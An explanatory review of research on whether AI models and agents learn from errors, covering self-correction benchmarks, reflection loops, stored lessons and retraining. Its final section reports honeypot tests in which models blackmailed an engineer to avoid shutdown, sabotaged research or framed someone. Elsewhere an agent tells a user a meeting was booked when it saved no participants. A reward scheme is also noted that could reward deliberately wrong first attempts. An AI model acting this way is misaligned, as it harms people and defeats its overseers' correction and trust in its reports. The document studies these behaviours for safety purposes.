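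When Kumar and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to revise its answers to competition mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. The model corrected 4.6% of the answers but changed 15.8% from right to wrong. They had told it that there might be an error in the solution, which probably encouraged unnecessary changes. With Self-Refine, the same model's accuracy fell by only one percentage point.

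### Problems that are easy to check

More recent models do better, at least on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had several models answer questions and then revise their answers without outside feedback. Revision improved the models' average results on every test, but how it helped depended on the task.

In one task, called SAT, a model must set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the list. Another test used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions whose answers are much harder to check. All figures in the table are percentages of questions.

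| Test and model | Right at first | Right after revision | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 | 32.5 | 2.1 |
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| SAT, DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 14.5 | 0.4 |
| Expert questions, Mistral Large | 9.5 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Expert questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| Expert questions, DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 8.5 |

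On SAT, Mistral Large corrected half of its wrong answers and kept 94% of its right ones, so it could evidently tell them apart. On the expert questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned 77% of its right answers. Its small gain was not statistically significant, and even DeepSeek V3.1's larger gain may have come from spending more time on the question rather than from finding mistakes. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with answering repeatedly and taking the most common answer, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

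They also compared results across a varied set of reasoning tasks and found that models improved more on tasks with answers that were easier to check. This fits Keith and Frese's suggestion that people learn from errors when they can see them. In Codenames, a word-association game with no single right clue, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower.

Stronger models may gain less from a separate round of revision because they already correct themselves while answering. Revision raised Gemini 3 Pro Preview's score on the open-ended reasoning questions only from 80.9% to 82.3%. Many current systems are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and their working often includes corrections. However, *More Yap Less Meaning* found that longer self-correction went with lower accuracy in small models, including reasoning models.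 That may partly be because harder problems lead to longer attempts.

### The same error in two places

When a model leaves an error uncorrected, it may lack the knowledge to fix it or may have failed to use that knowledge. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and says the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and Tsui inserts "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's reply and has the model continue from there. If the model corrects the user's error but not the one in its own reply, it knows the arithmetic but failed to use it.

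Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

For example, a model might reach the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 20% of the time when the error appears to be the model's own. Its blind spot would be 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. A model with accuracies of 8% and 2% would have the same blind spot, so the measure doesn't show how often a model gets the right answer.

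The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open, non-reasoning models. The tests ranged from trivial questions to mathematics solutions with errors that other models had actually made. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a smaller blind spot of 41.4%.

Tsui cut the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training, by adding the word "Wait" after the error. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot to begin with. Qwen3-14B, which can run with or without its reasoning mode, reached the right answer after 84.3% of the inserted errors with the mode on and 11.7% with it off. Adding "Wait" with the mode off raised this to 86.8%, so the model already had the ability to recover from most of these errors.

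Tsui suspected that ordinary fine-tuning examples caused the blind spot, because they contain almost no corrections. The typical example in several popular collections has none of the words that usually introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while typical examples written by reasoning models have 30 to 170. Tsui therefore fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from a reasoning collection, which reduced its average blind spot by 76.0%. The table shows how often the model reached the right answer.

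| Test | User's error, before | User's error, after | "Own" error, before | "Own" error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 79.7% | 67.8% | 13.6% | 61.9% |
| School mathematics | 65.2% | 55.6% | 1.9% | 36.3% |
| Errors from real model solutions | 18.1% | 29.5% | 2.0% | 23.2% |

Most of the change came from the model getting better at correcting errors in its own reply. But on two of the three tests, the model also got worse at correcting the user, which shrinks the blind spot but isn't an improvement.

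A more serious limitation is that every case in the benchmark contains an error. A model that treated every answer as wrong would score well, and the benchmark can't measure how many right answers it would change to wrong ones. "Wait" may do the same harm as the warning that Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini, after which the model changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones.

The two versions differ in where the error appears in the conversation as well as in who made it. An inserted reply such as "The answer is 3" already looks finished, so the model can stop there. When the error is in the user's message, the model has to write a new reply and may solve the problem from scratch without examining the error. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears.

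Tsui found a pattern in the internal activity of two models that distinguishes an error in the model's reply from one in the user's message. The average difference in activity between the two cases gives a direction, and pushing a model's activity along it makes the model process an error in its reply more like one in the user's message. On school mathematics, a strong push raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 19.0% to 60.8%, while an equally strong push in a random direction left it at 19.2%. The word "Wait" barely moved the models' activity along this direction, so it must work in some other way.

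### Errors that models really make

In addition to inserted errors, Tsui tested natural ones that three small models had made and left uncorrected. Tsui showed each model its own errors as if they came from a user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the test.

Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on how many errors the models knew enough to catch. The rest are ambiguous because the models may not have known the right answer, no matter where the error appeared. Some of the successes may also have come from a lucky second attempt. The 64.5% blind spot therefore doesn't mean that a model would fix most of its errors if they were attributed to someone else.

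In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap after training. They fine-tuned three models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights on four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training solutions contained inserted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. The models learned to write the admission and the correction, but not the error.

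This worked well on new inserted errors but poorly on errors that a model made naturally after training on clean solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, it recognised 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%. When models flagged a mistake but failed to fix it, they almost always repeated the same wrong step.

The inserted errors were realistic. For multiplication, Wu and colleagues checked 100 natural errors from each model, and their program could reproduce at least 95% of them exactly. Inserted and natural errors probably differ in where they occur. If a model gets 98% of steps right, an error inserted at random usually falls on a step the model can do, so its own calculation differs from the text. A natural error falls on a step the model has just got wrong, and repeating the calculation will probably give the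 same result.

### Training on the model's own attempts

Kumar and colleagues ran into this problem when they fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash to copy successful corrections. The model became better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts it had made before the fine-tuning, but worse at correcting the new first attempts it made afterward, which the training hadn't covered.

Training by copying could also stop a model from correcting its mistakes. This happened to one version after the researchers added examples in which both attempts were right, to discourage needless changes. It scored 55.0% on both attempts and changed no right answers to wrong ones.

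Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts solves the mismatch, but it can still teach the model not to revise. A model can earn full reward by giving the best first answer it can and then repeating it. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained in two stages. They first rewarded good second attempts while keeping the first attempts close to the original model's. They then rewarded both attempts, with a bonus for improvement:

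bonus = α × (score of second attempt − score of first attempt)

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If α is 2, correcting a wrong first answer adds a bonus of 2, changing a right one to a wrong one subtracts 2, and leaving the score unchanged adds nothing. Including the scores for both attempts, a correction totals 3, but two right answers total only 2. In principle, this could encourage a model to get the first attempt wrong on purpose. That doesn't seem to have happened in mathematics, where first attempts improved.

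The table compares this method, called SCoRe, with the alternatives on 500 mathematics problems.

| Method | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Copying corrections (best version) | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Kumar and colleagues trained a model to correct its own answers. Revision lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points but raised the trained model's by 4.4, an improvement of 15.6 points. The model mainly learned when to leave an answer alone, since 14.4 of those points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The trained model did have fewer wrong answers to correct, however, and it corrected 14.5% of them, compared with about 10% for the original model.

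Reinforcement learning that trains only the first attempt is a more demanding comparison. It reached 61.8% in one attempt, and SCoRe's two attempts beat that by 2.6 points, or 13 more problems out of 500. With a limit of 32 solutions per problem, revision used the extra computing better than separate attempts did. Sampling 16 solutions and revising each raised accuracy by 10.5 points, while taking the most common answer from 32 separate attempts raised it by 7.4.

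### Corrections in pretraining

Developers can also include corrected mistakes in the text a model is first trained on. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on artificial school mathematics problems, such as finding how many backpacks a school has from a chain of other quantities. The models' most common mistake was to start calculating a quantity before they had everything it depended on.

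Noticing that a model had tried to calculate a quantity too early was easier than avoiding the mistake. A small classifier added to the model used its internal activity to tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate, but it detected only about 60% of the model's actual mistakes. Letting the model go back and try again after each detected error raised accuracy on one set of hard problems only from 78% to 80%.

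Ye and colleagues then put mistakes into the training solutions, each followed by a marker meaning "go back" and the correct step. Accuracy on the hard problems rose from 78% to about 94% with the most mistakes, even though the model was trained on fewer problems to keep the total amount of text the same. Training on mistakes rarely caused the models to make errors, unless the solutions contained very many. It also helped to simply insert a step from later in the solution and then retract it, which seems to teach the model not to skip ahead.

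These gains are much larger than those Wu and colleagues found, perhaps because mistakes in these problems are easy to spot. Once a model names a quantity, it only has to check whether it already knows the other quantities needed to calculate it. A multiplication step is about as hard to check as to do. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, too, two of the three models gained about 10 points on Sudoku, where moves are easy to check, but none gained more than five points on multiplication.

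Ye and colleagues advise against leaving such training until later. They took a model trained only on error-free solutions and fine-tuned it on corrected mistakes using LoRA, which reduces computation by freezing the original weights and training a small number of additional ones. The model's average accuracy across all tests was 91.8% before fine-tuning and between 85.2% and 92.9% after, depending on the settings. Fine-tuning all the weights raised accuracy to 96.9%, but required as much training text as the original training.

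*RetrySQL* (Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for a model that writes database queries. Training all the model's weights on corrected mistakes gave 58.7% accuracy, compared with 54.7% for training on error-free solutions. LoRA training on corrected mistakes reached at most 50.1%. But the paper compares that score with full training on error-free solutions, not with LoRA training on them, so the low score may only mean that LoRA was worse at teaching the task.

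Tsui's fine-tuning also used LoRA but succeeded, and the models' earlier training may explain the difference. Ye and colleagues' models had never seen a correction, whereas Llama-3.1-8B had learned from a vast range of text before Tsui fine-tuned it. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), a study by the company Essential AI, found that OLMo-2 models could already correct some errors partway through ordinary pretraining when prompted only with "Wait". They corrected some inserted errors in 231 of 240 combinations of test and training stage, and some of their own errors in 154.

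The two numbers suggest that a model like Llama may have had an ability that light fine-tuning could bring out. They aren't a fair comparison of difficulty, because a single success was enough to count and the collections of inserted errors were much larger.

Tsui and Ye also measured different things. Tsui tested whether the model reached the right answer after an inserted error, while Ye and colleagues tested overall accuracy when the model worked alone. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) suggests why this difference matters. It used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B on replies that start off-topic, admit the error and then answer correctly. The researchers then pushed the model off-topic by altering its internal activity. With more correction examples in training, the model tried to correct itself more often, but its attempts were no more likely to succeed,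 perhaps partly because the interference continued. Even so, Tsui's and Ye's results are compatible if light fine-tuning makes a model use its existing ability to repair errors more often without improving that ability much.

### Does self-correction carry to new subjects?

The tendency to re-examine an answer seems to transfer well. Over 98% of Tsui's fine-tuning examples were about subjects other than mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematics tests. Tsui also tested a Llama model with 70 billion weights that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 600,000 reasoning examples. On a task that requires tracking objects as people swap them, it reached the right answer after 95.0% of errors in its own reply, compared with 12.7% for the version without this training. On logical deduction, the figures were 69.4% and 37.1%. The reasoning examples may have included similar puzzles, so only the mathematics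 result clearly involves a change of subject.

There is less evidence that the ability to repair natural errors transfers. Kumar and colleagues used SCoRe to train a model on one collection of short programming problems, then tested it on another. Revising its programs raised the model's accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%, while the original model improved from 53.7% to 56.7%. A model trained to copy corrections was almost as good as the SCoRe model at fixing another model's programs, but on average it made its own programs worse. SCoRe's result is a clear gain on new instances, the second rung of the ladder. Ye and colleagues' models, trained on problems with at most 15 steps, also succeeded on problems with up to 23, but these were longer problems of the same kind.

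None of these experiments trained a model to correct itself in one subject, then tested it in another and counted both the natural errors it fixed and the right answers it changed to wrong ones. Without both counts, it is hard to tell whether a model has become better at judging when an answer is wrong or has just picked up a general habit of saying "wait".

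## Do the lessons an AI agent draws from failure help on new tasks?

An AI agent is a language model that can also take actions, such as running commands, searching the web or sending email. An agent that corrects a mistake in one session normally starts the next with the same weights and an empty context, so it is just as likely to make the mistake again. Developers can have the agent write down what it learned and give it those notes later. The notes help with a new task only if they contain something that isn't specific to the old one.

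### Attempt, reflect, retry

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a loop that many later systems build on. The agent attempts a task, and an evaluator decides whether it failed by comparing the answer with the right one, running program tests, or applying a simple rule, such as counting more than 30 actions as a failure. After a failure, the agent reads the record of its attempt and writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to do instead. It then retries the same task with its latest reflections, usually one to three, in its context.

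On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as chilling a tomato in the fridge, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. Its success rate was 22 percentage points higher than when it retried without reflections.

This success came from repeating the same task, the first rung of the ladder. According to Shinn and colleagues, the reflections helped partly by letting the agent search a room thoroughly over several attempts. A note that the spatula isn't in the first three drawers is useful only in that kitchen.

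If every task the agent eventually solves counts as a success, as in pass@k, retrying alone raises its score. An agent that learns nothing but has a 30% chance of success on each attempt would solve a task within 12 attempts almost 99% of the time. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so retrying helps less than this on average, but any claim that lessons help still needs a comparison with plain retries.

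Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, compared ways of retrying failed repairs on 75 real bugs in Python programs. The model gpt-5.4-mini failed in 181 of its first attempts, then retried each one under several conditions, always starting from the original code. A plain retry, with no information about the failure, fixed the bug in 54 cases. A retry with a lesson the model had written fixed it in 67, and a retry with the transcript of the failed attempt fixed it in 71.

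None of the differences from a plain retry was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study was too small to rule out a useful benefit, but the agent could have achieved most of what it did with a lesson by simply trying again. It scored 1.7 points lower with the lesson than with the transcript the lesson summarised (95% interval −8.7 to 4.9), even though writing the lesson took an extra call to the model. In an earlier test on questions about Wikipedia articles, however, Shinn and colleagues found that adding a reflection to the record of the last attempt raised accuracy by 8 points.

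Whether a retry succeeded depended more on the particular failure than on the kind of memory. Ye and colleagues retried 181 failures under five conditions. Of these, 63 stayed unsolved under all five, and 17 were solved under all five.

### Lessons for tasks the agent hasn't seen

*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) prepares an agent for other tasks by having it practise on training tasks, using Reflexion to retry the ones it fails. A model then compares a failed attempt with a successful one at the same task, which resembles Winston's pairing of a near miss with a correct example. The model also looks for patterns among successes on different tasks.

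The model builds a list of general rules from these comparisons. Each new rule starts with a score of two, which the model raises or lowers depending on whether later comparisons support the rule. Rules that reach zero are deleted. At test time, the agent gets one attempt at each new task, with the full list of rules and the records of its past successes on the most similar tasks.

ExpeL did better than earlier methods in three domains. But its agent had successful examples to imitate as well as rules, so the overall result doesn't show how much the failures contributed.

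*Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Allard, Teinturier and colleagues, 2026) compared lessons from failures with lessons from successes. The tests used Gaia2, a simulated phone with 12 apps. Its tasks take place in separate "universes" that have the same apps but different contacts, files and calendars. The agent, GPT-5-mini, gathered experience in eight universes and was tested in two others.

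After one attempt at each training task, the agent wrote a lesson on what to do and when. One lesson was to look up addresses in the contacts app before emailing the guests of a calendar event. For each test task, another model picked the 20 most relevant lessons. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| What the agent received | Execution (48 tasks) | Search (28 tasks) |
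|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.1 | 53.6 |
| Raw records of earlier attempts | 41.7 | 51.2 |
| Lessons from failures and successes | 51.4 | 60.7 |
| Lessons from failures only | 50.0 | 67.9 |
| Lessons from successes only | 52.1 | 47.6 |

Lessons from failure helped most on search tasks, where the agent has to find information, while lessons from success helped most on execution tasks, where it has to carry out a series of steps. Allard and colleagues suggest that the agent learns from failures which search strategies to rule out, and from successes which sequences of actions are worth repeating.

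The evidence for this pattern is stronger on search than on execution. Failure lessons beat success lessons by 20 points on search, or nearly six tasks out of 28, while success lessons led by only 2.1 points on execution, or one task out of 48. The results fit equally well with the simpler view that failure lessons helped on both kinds of task and success lessons helped only on execution.

These tasks are new instances, the second rung of the ladder, because the apps stayed the same and only the data changed. The lessons improved the agent's consistency more than its capability. The share of tasks it solved in all three runs rose by 8 to 11 percentage points, while the share it solved at least once rose less.

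The same method helped little on τ²-bench, a customer service test in which the agent talks to a simulated user. Average success rose from 36.7% to 38.0%, but success on telecom support fell from 30.0% to 28.3%. Allard and colleagues point out that the telecom tasks combine smaller problems in many different ways, so a stored lesson is less likely to match a new task. Adaptive transfer would require the agent to recombine its lessons, and there is no sign that it did.

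### Training a model to write better lessons

If models write lessons that are too specific, developers could train them to write more general ones. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) did this with two copies of Qwen2.5-7B. One copy, the actor, attempts each task in a batch of three or five once. The other, the reflector, reads the records of those attempts and rewrites the actor's instructions. The actor then attempts a new batch of the same type, and the cycle repeats ten times.

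Only the reflector is trained. For each batch it reads, it writes several sets of instructions, and the actor replays the batch with each one. Reinforcement learning then favours the instructions that led to the most successes. The reward measures success on a retry, though the aim is to help with future tasks. The researchers told the reflector to write for future tasks, to discourage instructions that fit only the last batch.

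They trained one pair of reflectors on four types of ALFWorld chores and another pair on four types of MiniHack tasks, which take place on a small grid. They then tested the reflectors on task types left out of training. The table shows the actor's success rates in percent, with the batch size in brackets.

| New task type | Starting instructions | Untrained reflector (3) | Trained reflector (3) | Untrained reflector (5) | Trained reflector (5) |
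|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool an object and place it | 13.3 | 42.4 | 49.2 | 38.8 | 48.0 |
| Find and place two objects | 27.7 | 34.6 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 41.2 |
| Cross a dark room | 35.0 | 48.4 | 51.9 | 42.8 | 48.1 |
| Read an item | 29.1 | 34.7 | 38.4 | 32.2 | 40.0 |
| Put on an item | 24.8 | 26.6 | 30.0 | 22.8 | 34.1 |
| Zap with a wand | 10.4 | 18.8 | 14.1 | 23.1 | 27.8 |

The trained reflector did better than the untrained one in 11 of 12 comparisons. Its average advantage was 3.4 points with batches of three and 8.5 with batches of five. The exception was the zapping task with batches of three, where the trained reflector scored 14.1% and the untrained one scored 18.8%. Shalev and colleagues suggest that batches of three were too small for such a hard task. They trained the reflector with GRPO, so it gets no training signal from a batch when every candidate set of instructions scores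 zero.

The improvement over the starting instructions is probably exaggerated. Each run produced ten sets of instructions, and the researchers picked the best one using the same tasks that supplied its reported score. If every set gave the actor a 30% chance of success on each of 32 tasks, the best of the ten scores would still average more than 40% by luck. Trained and untrained reflectors both had this advantage, so the comparison between them is fairer.

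The actor and the reflector faced different kinds of transfer. The actor's instructions came from tasks of one type and were tested on other tasks of that type, which is near transfer. The reflector had to handle task types it had never trained on, though some closely resembled the training types. For example, it trained on heating an object and placing it, and was tested on cooling an object and placing it.

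A harder test used the reflectors trained on MiniHack to write instructions for ALFWorld. With batches of three, the trained reflector did worse than the untrained one on all six types of chore, averaging 43.9% against 52.3%. With batches of five, it did better on four of the six and averaged 54.0% against 48.2%. When each reflector used its best batch size, the trained one led by less than two points. This is weak evidence that skill at writing lessons carries over to a very different environment.

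### Lessons stored as added weights

Written lessons take up space in the model's context, and the model may ignore them. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) instead stored lessons in small sets of added weights. When their agent fails a task, it reflects on the attempt and writes up to 24 short examples of what it should have done. Training on these examples produces a LoRA adapter, in which the number of trained weights is about 0.02% of the number of weights in the original model.

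The agent loads the adapter and tries again. If it fails again, it removes the adapter and makes one last attempt with the original model, which is told only that an earlier attempt failed. The adapter then goes into a library. When the agent later fails a task with a similar description, it can load that adapter instead of training a new one.

On GAIA, a set of 165 questions that call for web searches, calculations and reading files, Qwen3.6-27B's success rate rose from 38.8% to 55.8%, entirely from retrying failed tasks. The model solved 64 tasks at first, another 21 on retries with an adapter, and seven more on the final retry without one.

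The gain of 28 tasks is highly significant by the paper's statistical test, but that test compares up to three attempts with one. Extra attempts can't lower the score, because a task the agent has already solved still counts. Two plain retries recovered 18 tasks, while one retry with an adapter recovered 21. This suggests that the lessons helped, but much less than the gain of 28 implies.

The lessons also lasted. Kansal and colleagues ran the agent three times on each of 185 tasks it had previously failed, allowing up to two attempts per run. It solved 18.9% of the tasks in all three runs, compared with 9.7% for the original model. The agent therefore repeated fewer old errors, but rote avoidance could explain that.

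Two further tests used new tasks:

- **From easier to harder tasks.** The agent trained 28 adapters on GAIA questions it had failed at the easiest level, then attempted 86 questions from the next level. Success rose from 40.7% to 51.2%, or by nine tasks. A plain second attempt would have brought it to 43%, or two more tasks.
- **From operations to workflow tasks.** In Claw-Eval, agents use simulated email, calendars and business software. With three adapters from operations tasks, success on 24 workflow tasks rose from 75.0% to 87.5%. That is an increase from 18 tasks to 21.

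The first result is fairly good evidence of near transfer, because it is larger than retrying alone can explain. The second is much weaker evidence. Across all of Claw-Eval, two more attempts without a lesson solved about a quarter of the failed tasks, so one or two of the six failed workflow tasks might have been solved that way too.

In both tests, the agent loaded an adapter only after it had failed once, so the lessons helped it recover from failures on new tasks but didn't prevent them. The method also depends on detecting the failure, which agents often can't do without outside feedback. In the GAIA experiment, a program detected failures by comparing each answer with the correct one.

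When Kansal and colleagues deliberately loaded the least relevant adapter, the agent recovered only 9.6% of its failures, fewer than with plain retrying. Training one adapter on all the failures together recovered at most 16.7%, compared with 27.7% for the full method. If each adapter had taught a general habit of careful work, even an unrelated one should have helped a little. These results suggest instead that each adapter is useful mainly for problems similar to the failure that produced it.

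Another experiment suggests the opposite. With a library limited to three adapters, the agent's success on GAIA still rose by 16.3 points, almost as much as with a new adapter for every failure. Three adapters can't hold the details of about a hundred different failures, so either they captured something fairly general or much of the gain came from the extra attempts.

### Why do the same failures come back?

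Storing a lesson doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it. In *DeepEdu-F*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed an agent through 500 financial calculations as it added lessons to a "playbook". The agent got 142 calculations wrong, and 115 of those failures (81%) resembled at least one later failure.

To measure how similar the failures were, the researchers used a program to turn a written description of each error and its likely cause into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. They counted two failures as related if the similarity was above 0.8.

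This measure is hard to interpret because nobody knows how often unrelated failures would pass the threshold. The descriptions all concern the same kind of calculation, so they probably share much of their wording. An early failure also has more than a hundred later failures it could match. If 4% of unrelated pairs passed, about 82% of the failures would have at least one later match by chance.

However, if matches occurred at that rate by chance alone, only about 23% of the failures would have five or more later matches. The actual share was 51%, so some types of error probably did recur. But the analysis had no comparison run without the playbook, so the agent might have made even more of these errors without it.

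Accumulating too many lessons can also make an agent less accurate. In a second experiment, on labelling financial terms, the agent could add lessons but never change or delete them. After 1,000 training tasks, it had 919 lessons, totalling about 147,000 tokens. Its accuracy on separate validation questions peaked at 57% after 150 tasks, then fell to 7%. By the end, 72% of its responses contained no answer that the marking program could extract, so the small model apparently failed because its instructions were too long, rather than because any one lesson misled it.

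Nguyen and colleagues improved the results by letting the agent revise, merge and delete lessons, and by showing it earlier confirmed failures when it analysed a new one. Accuracy on new questions rose from 70.0% to 80.5% for the calculations and from 53.6% to 59.7% for the labels. These figures come from single runs of one small model, and the new questions were of the same kind as the training questions.

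Reflection can also make an agent worse. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested several methods with the small model Qwen3-8B on five benchmarks of long tasks that require tools. VitaBench, which covers services such as food delivery and travel booking, was the hardest for the plain model. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Method | VitaBench | τ²-Bench | Average of all five |
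|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 11.4 | 26.2 | 40.2 |
| Reflexion | 6.8 | 34.5 | 44.7 |
| ExpeL | 7.3 | 33.6 | 37.9 |
| Agent-R (trained on corrected attempts) | 7.3 | 30.6 | 40.1 |
| Agent-Reflex | 17.5 | 62.1 | 58.6 |

All three older methods scored below the plain model on VitaBench but above it on τ²-Bench. Almost all of the VitaBench loss came from one of its four groups of tasks, where the plain model scored 24.8% and the older methods between 8% and 11%, so it is less clear that reflection fails on long tasks in general. Dong and colleagues suggest that one reason it might is that the model that failed also writes the critique. If it accepted a wrong result from a tool the first time, it will probably accept it again.

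Agent-Reflex trains the model on recoveries from failed attempts, which a program has checked. After a failure, the researchers return the task to the point just before the first mistake, give the model a relevant lesson and let it continue. They keep the continuation only if it succeeds, and they remove the lesson from the training text so that the model learns to recover without a hint. Other training examples restart the task or include a correction from a simulated user. The researchers then train the model further with reinforcement learning.

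The training tasks came from hundreds of simulated services and the tests from separate benchmarks, so this is broader transfer than when only the contacts or files change. But practice in many environments could explain much of the transfer. EnvScaler, a method that trains on simulated environments without these lessons, scored 15.8% on VitaBench, close to Agent-Reflex's 17.5%. The gap was much larger on τ²-Bench, where EnvScaler scored 37.9% and Agent-Reflex scored 62.1%. In a version of τ²-Bench with unreliable tools and users, Agent-Reflex's score fell from 45.9% to 41.3% when the examples that start just before a mistake were left out.

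### Lessons that go out of date

Even a correct lesson can become harmful when circumstances change. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, studied agents that remembered a success rather than a failure. In one case, an agent booked a meeting through a calendar service by listing the participants under "attendees". The service then renamed that field "guests" without announcing the change. For the next meeting, the agent's tool instructions listed the new name, but the agent used the old one. The service accepted the request but saved a meeting with no participants, and the agent told the user that everything was arranged.

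Xu and colleagues tested six models. When the documentation left out what a value meant, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest, agents with no experience succeeded 63% of the time. Agents with up-to-date experience always succeeded. Agents whose experience came from before the change succeeded only 23% of the time. They compare this negative transfer to the water-jar puzzles.

Complete documentation didn't solve the problem, because experienced agents rarely looked at it. They searched it before making their first change in at most 6% of runs. Telling the agents about the update barely helped. Having them check the saved result afterwards worked, but took more than twice as many model calls.

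Agents also copied good habits from their earlier experience. In some tests, the researchers wrote that experience themselves, and including a single checking step removed most of the harm because agents repeated the check along with the rest of the procedure. If an agent has learned to write "attendees", that fix stops working when the field changes, but the agent can discover the change if it has also learned to check.

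## Does correcting a model's misconduct teach a principle or a patch?

Misconduct differs from a mistake, such as filling in the wrong field of a calendar, because the agent chooses a harmful way to reach its goal. In 2025, the AI developer Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did this in fictional tests, including by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

A developer can retrain a model until it stops blackmailing people in tests. The model may then have learned not to harm people to get its way, or it may have learned only how to behave in stories about blackmail. Developers can't write training examples for every kind of misconduct, so it matters which it learned.

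### After the blackmail tests

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct misconduct in its Claude models. The researchers used honeypots, fictional scenarios that give a model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In the three test scenarios, the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the tests on average.

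Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame a gap in the Claude 4 models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. When the model had to act on its own, it relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, including from science fiction. In one test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude.

Training the model on similar scenarios, the obvious remedy, reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. The researchers generated tens of thousands of these scenarios, collected the model's responses and trained it on about 10,000 in which it behaved well.

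The researchers then had the model write its responses under instructions to, for example, think carefully about the role of AI agents and oppose deception. The model still turned down the unethical option, but it now spent more of its response on its values and obligations. Training on these responses, with the instructions removed, reduced misconduct to about 3%.

In the most efficient training data, a user rather than the model faced a dilemma and asked for advice. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of honeypots.

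| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good responses to similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Responses that also reason about values | 29 million | about 3% |
| Responses that also reason about values, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice worked only after Claude edited it. In the last step of producing it, Claude compared each response with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the response to fit it better. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Skipping an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%.

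Anthropic used the failures to identify what the model needed to practise but trained it only on good responses, so the experiment doesn't show what a model can learn from its own bad ones. Anthropic was also studying its own models with its own tests, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers may get different results.

### Why a near-perfect score can mislead

Anthropic included honeypot scenarios in the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 then almost never used blackmail in the original tests. But in situations far from its training scenarios, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on honeypots. The original tests could not show this difference because Sonnet 4.5 scored near 0% on them and Opus 4.5 scored 0%.

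Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time in each of the 100 kinds of situation its developer cares about, and the developer tests only one. If correction teaches a patch that eliminates misconduct only in the tested situation, the model gets a perfect score, but its average rate of misconduct is still 19.8%. If correction teaches a principle that reduces misconduct to 5% everywhere, the model scores worse on the test but is much safer overall. Before the model is trained on scenarios similar to the test, its score gives some indication of how it behaves in the other 99 situations. After that training, the score mostly shows whether the training worked on the situation it targeted.

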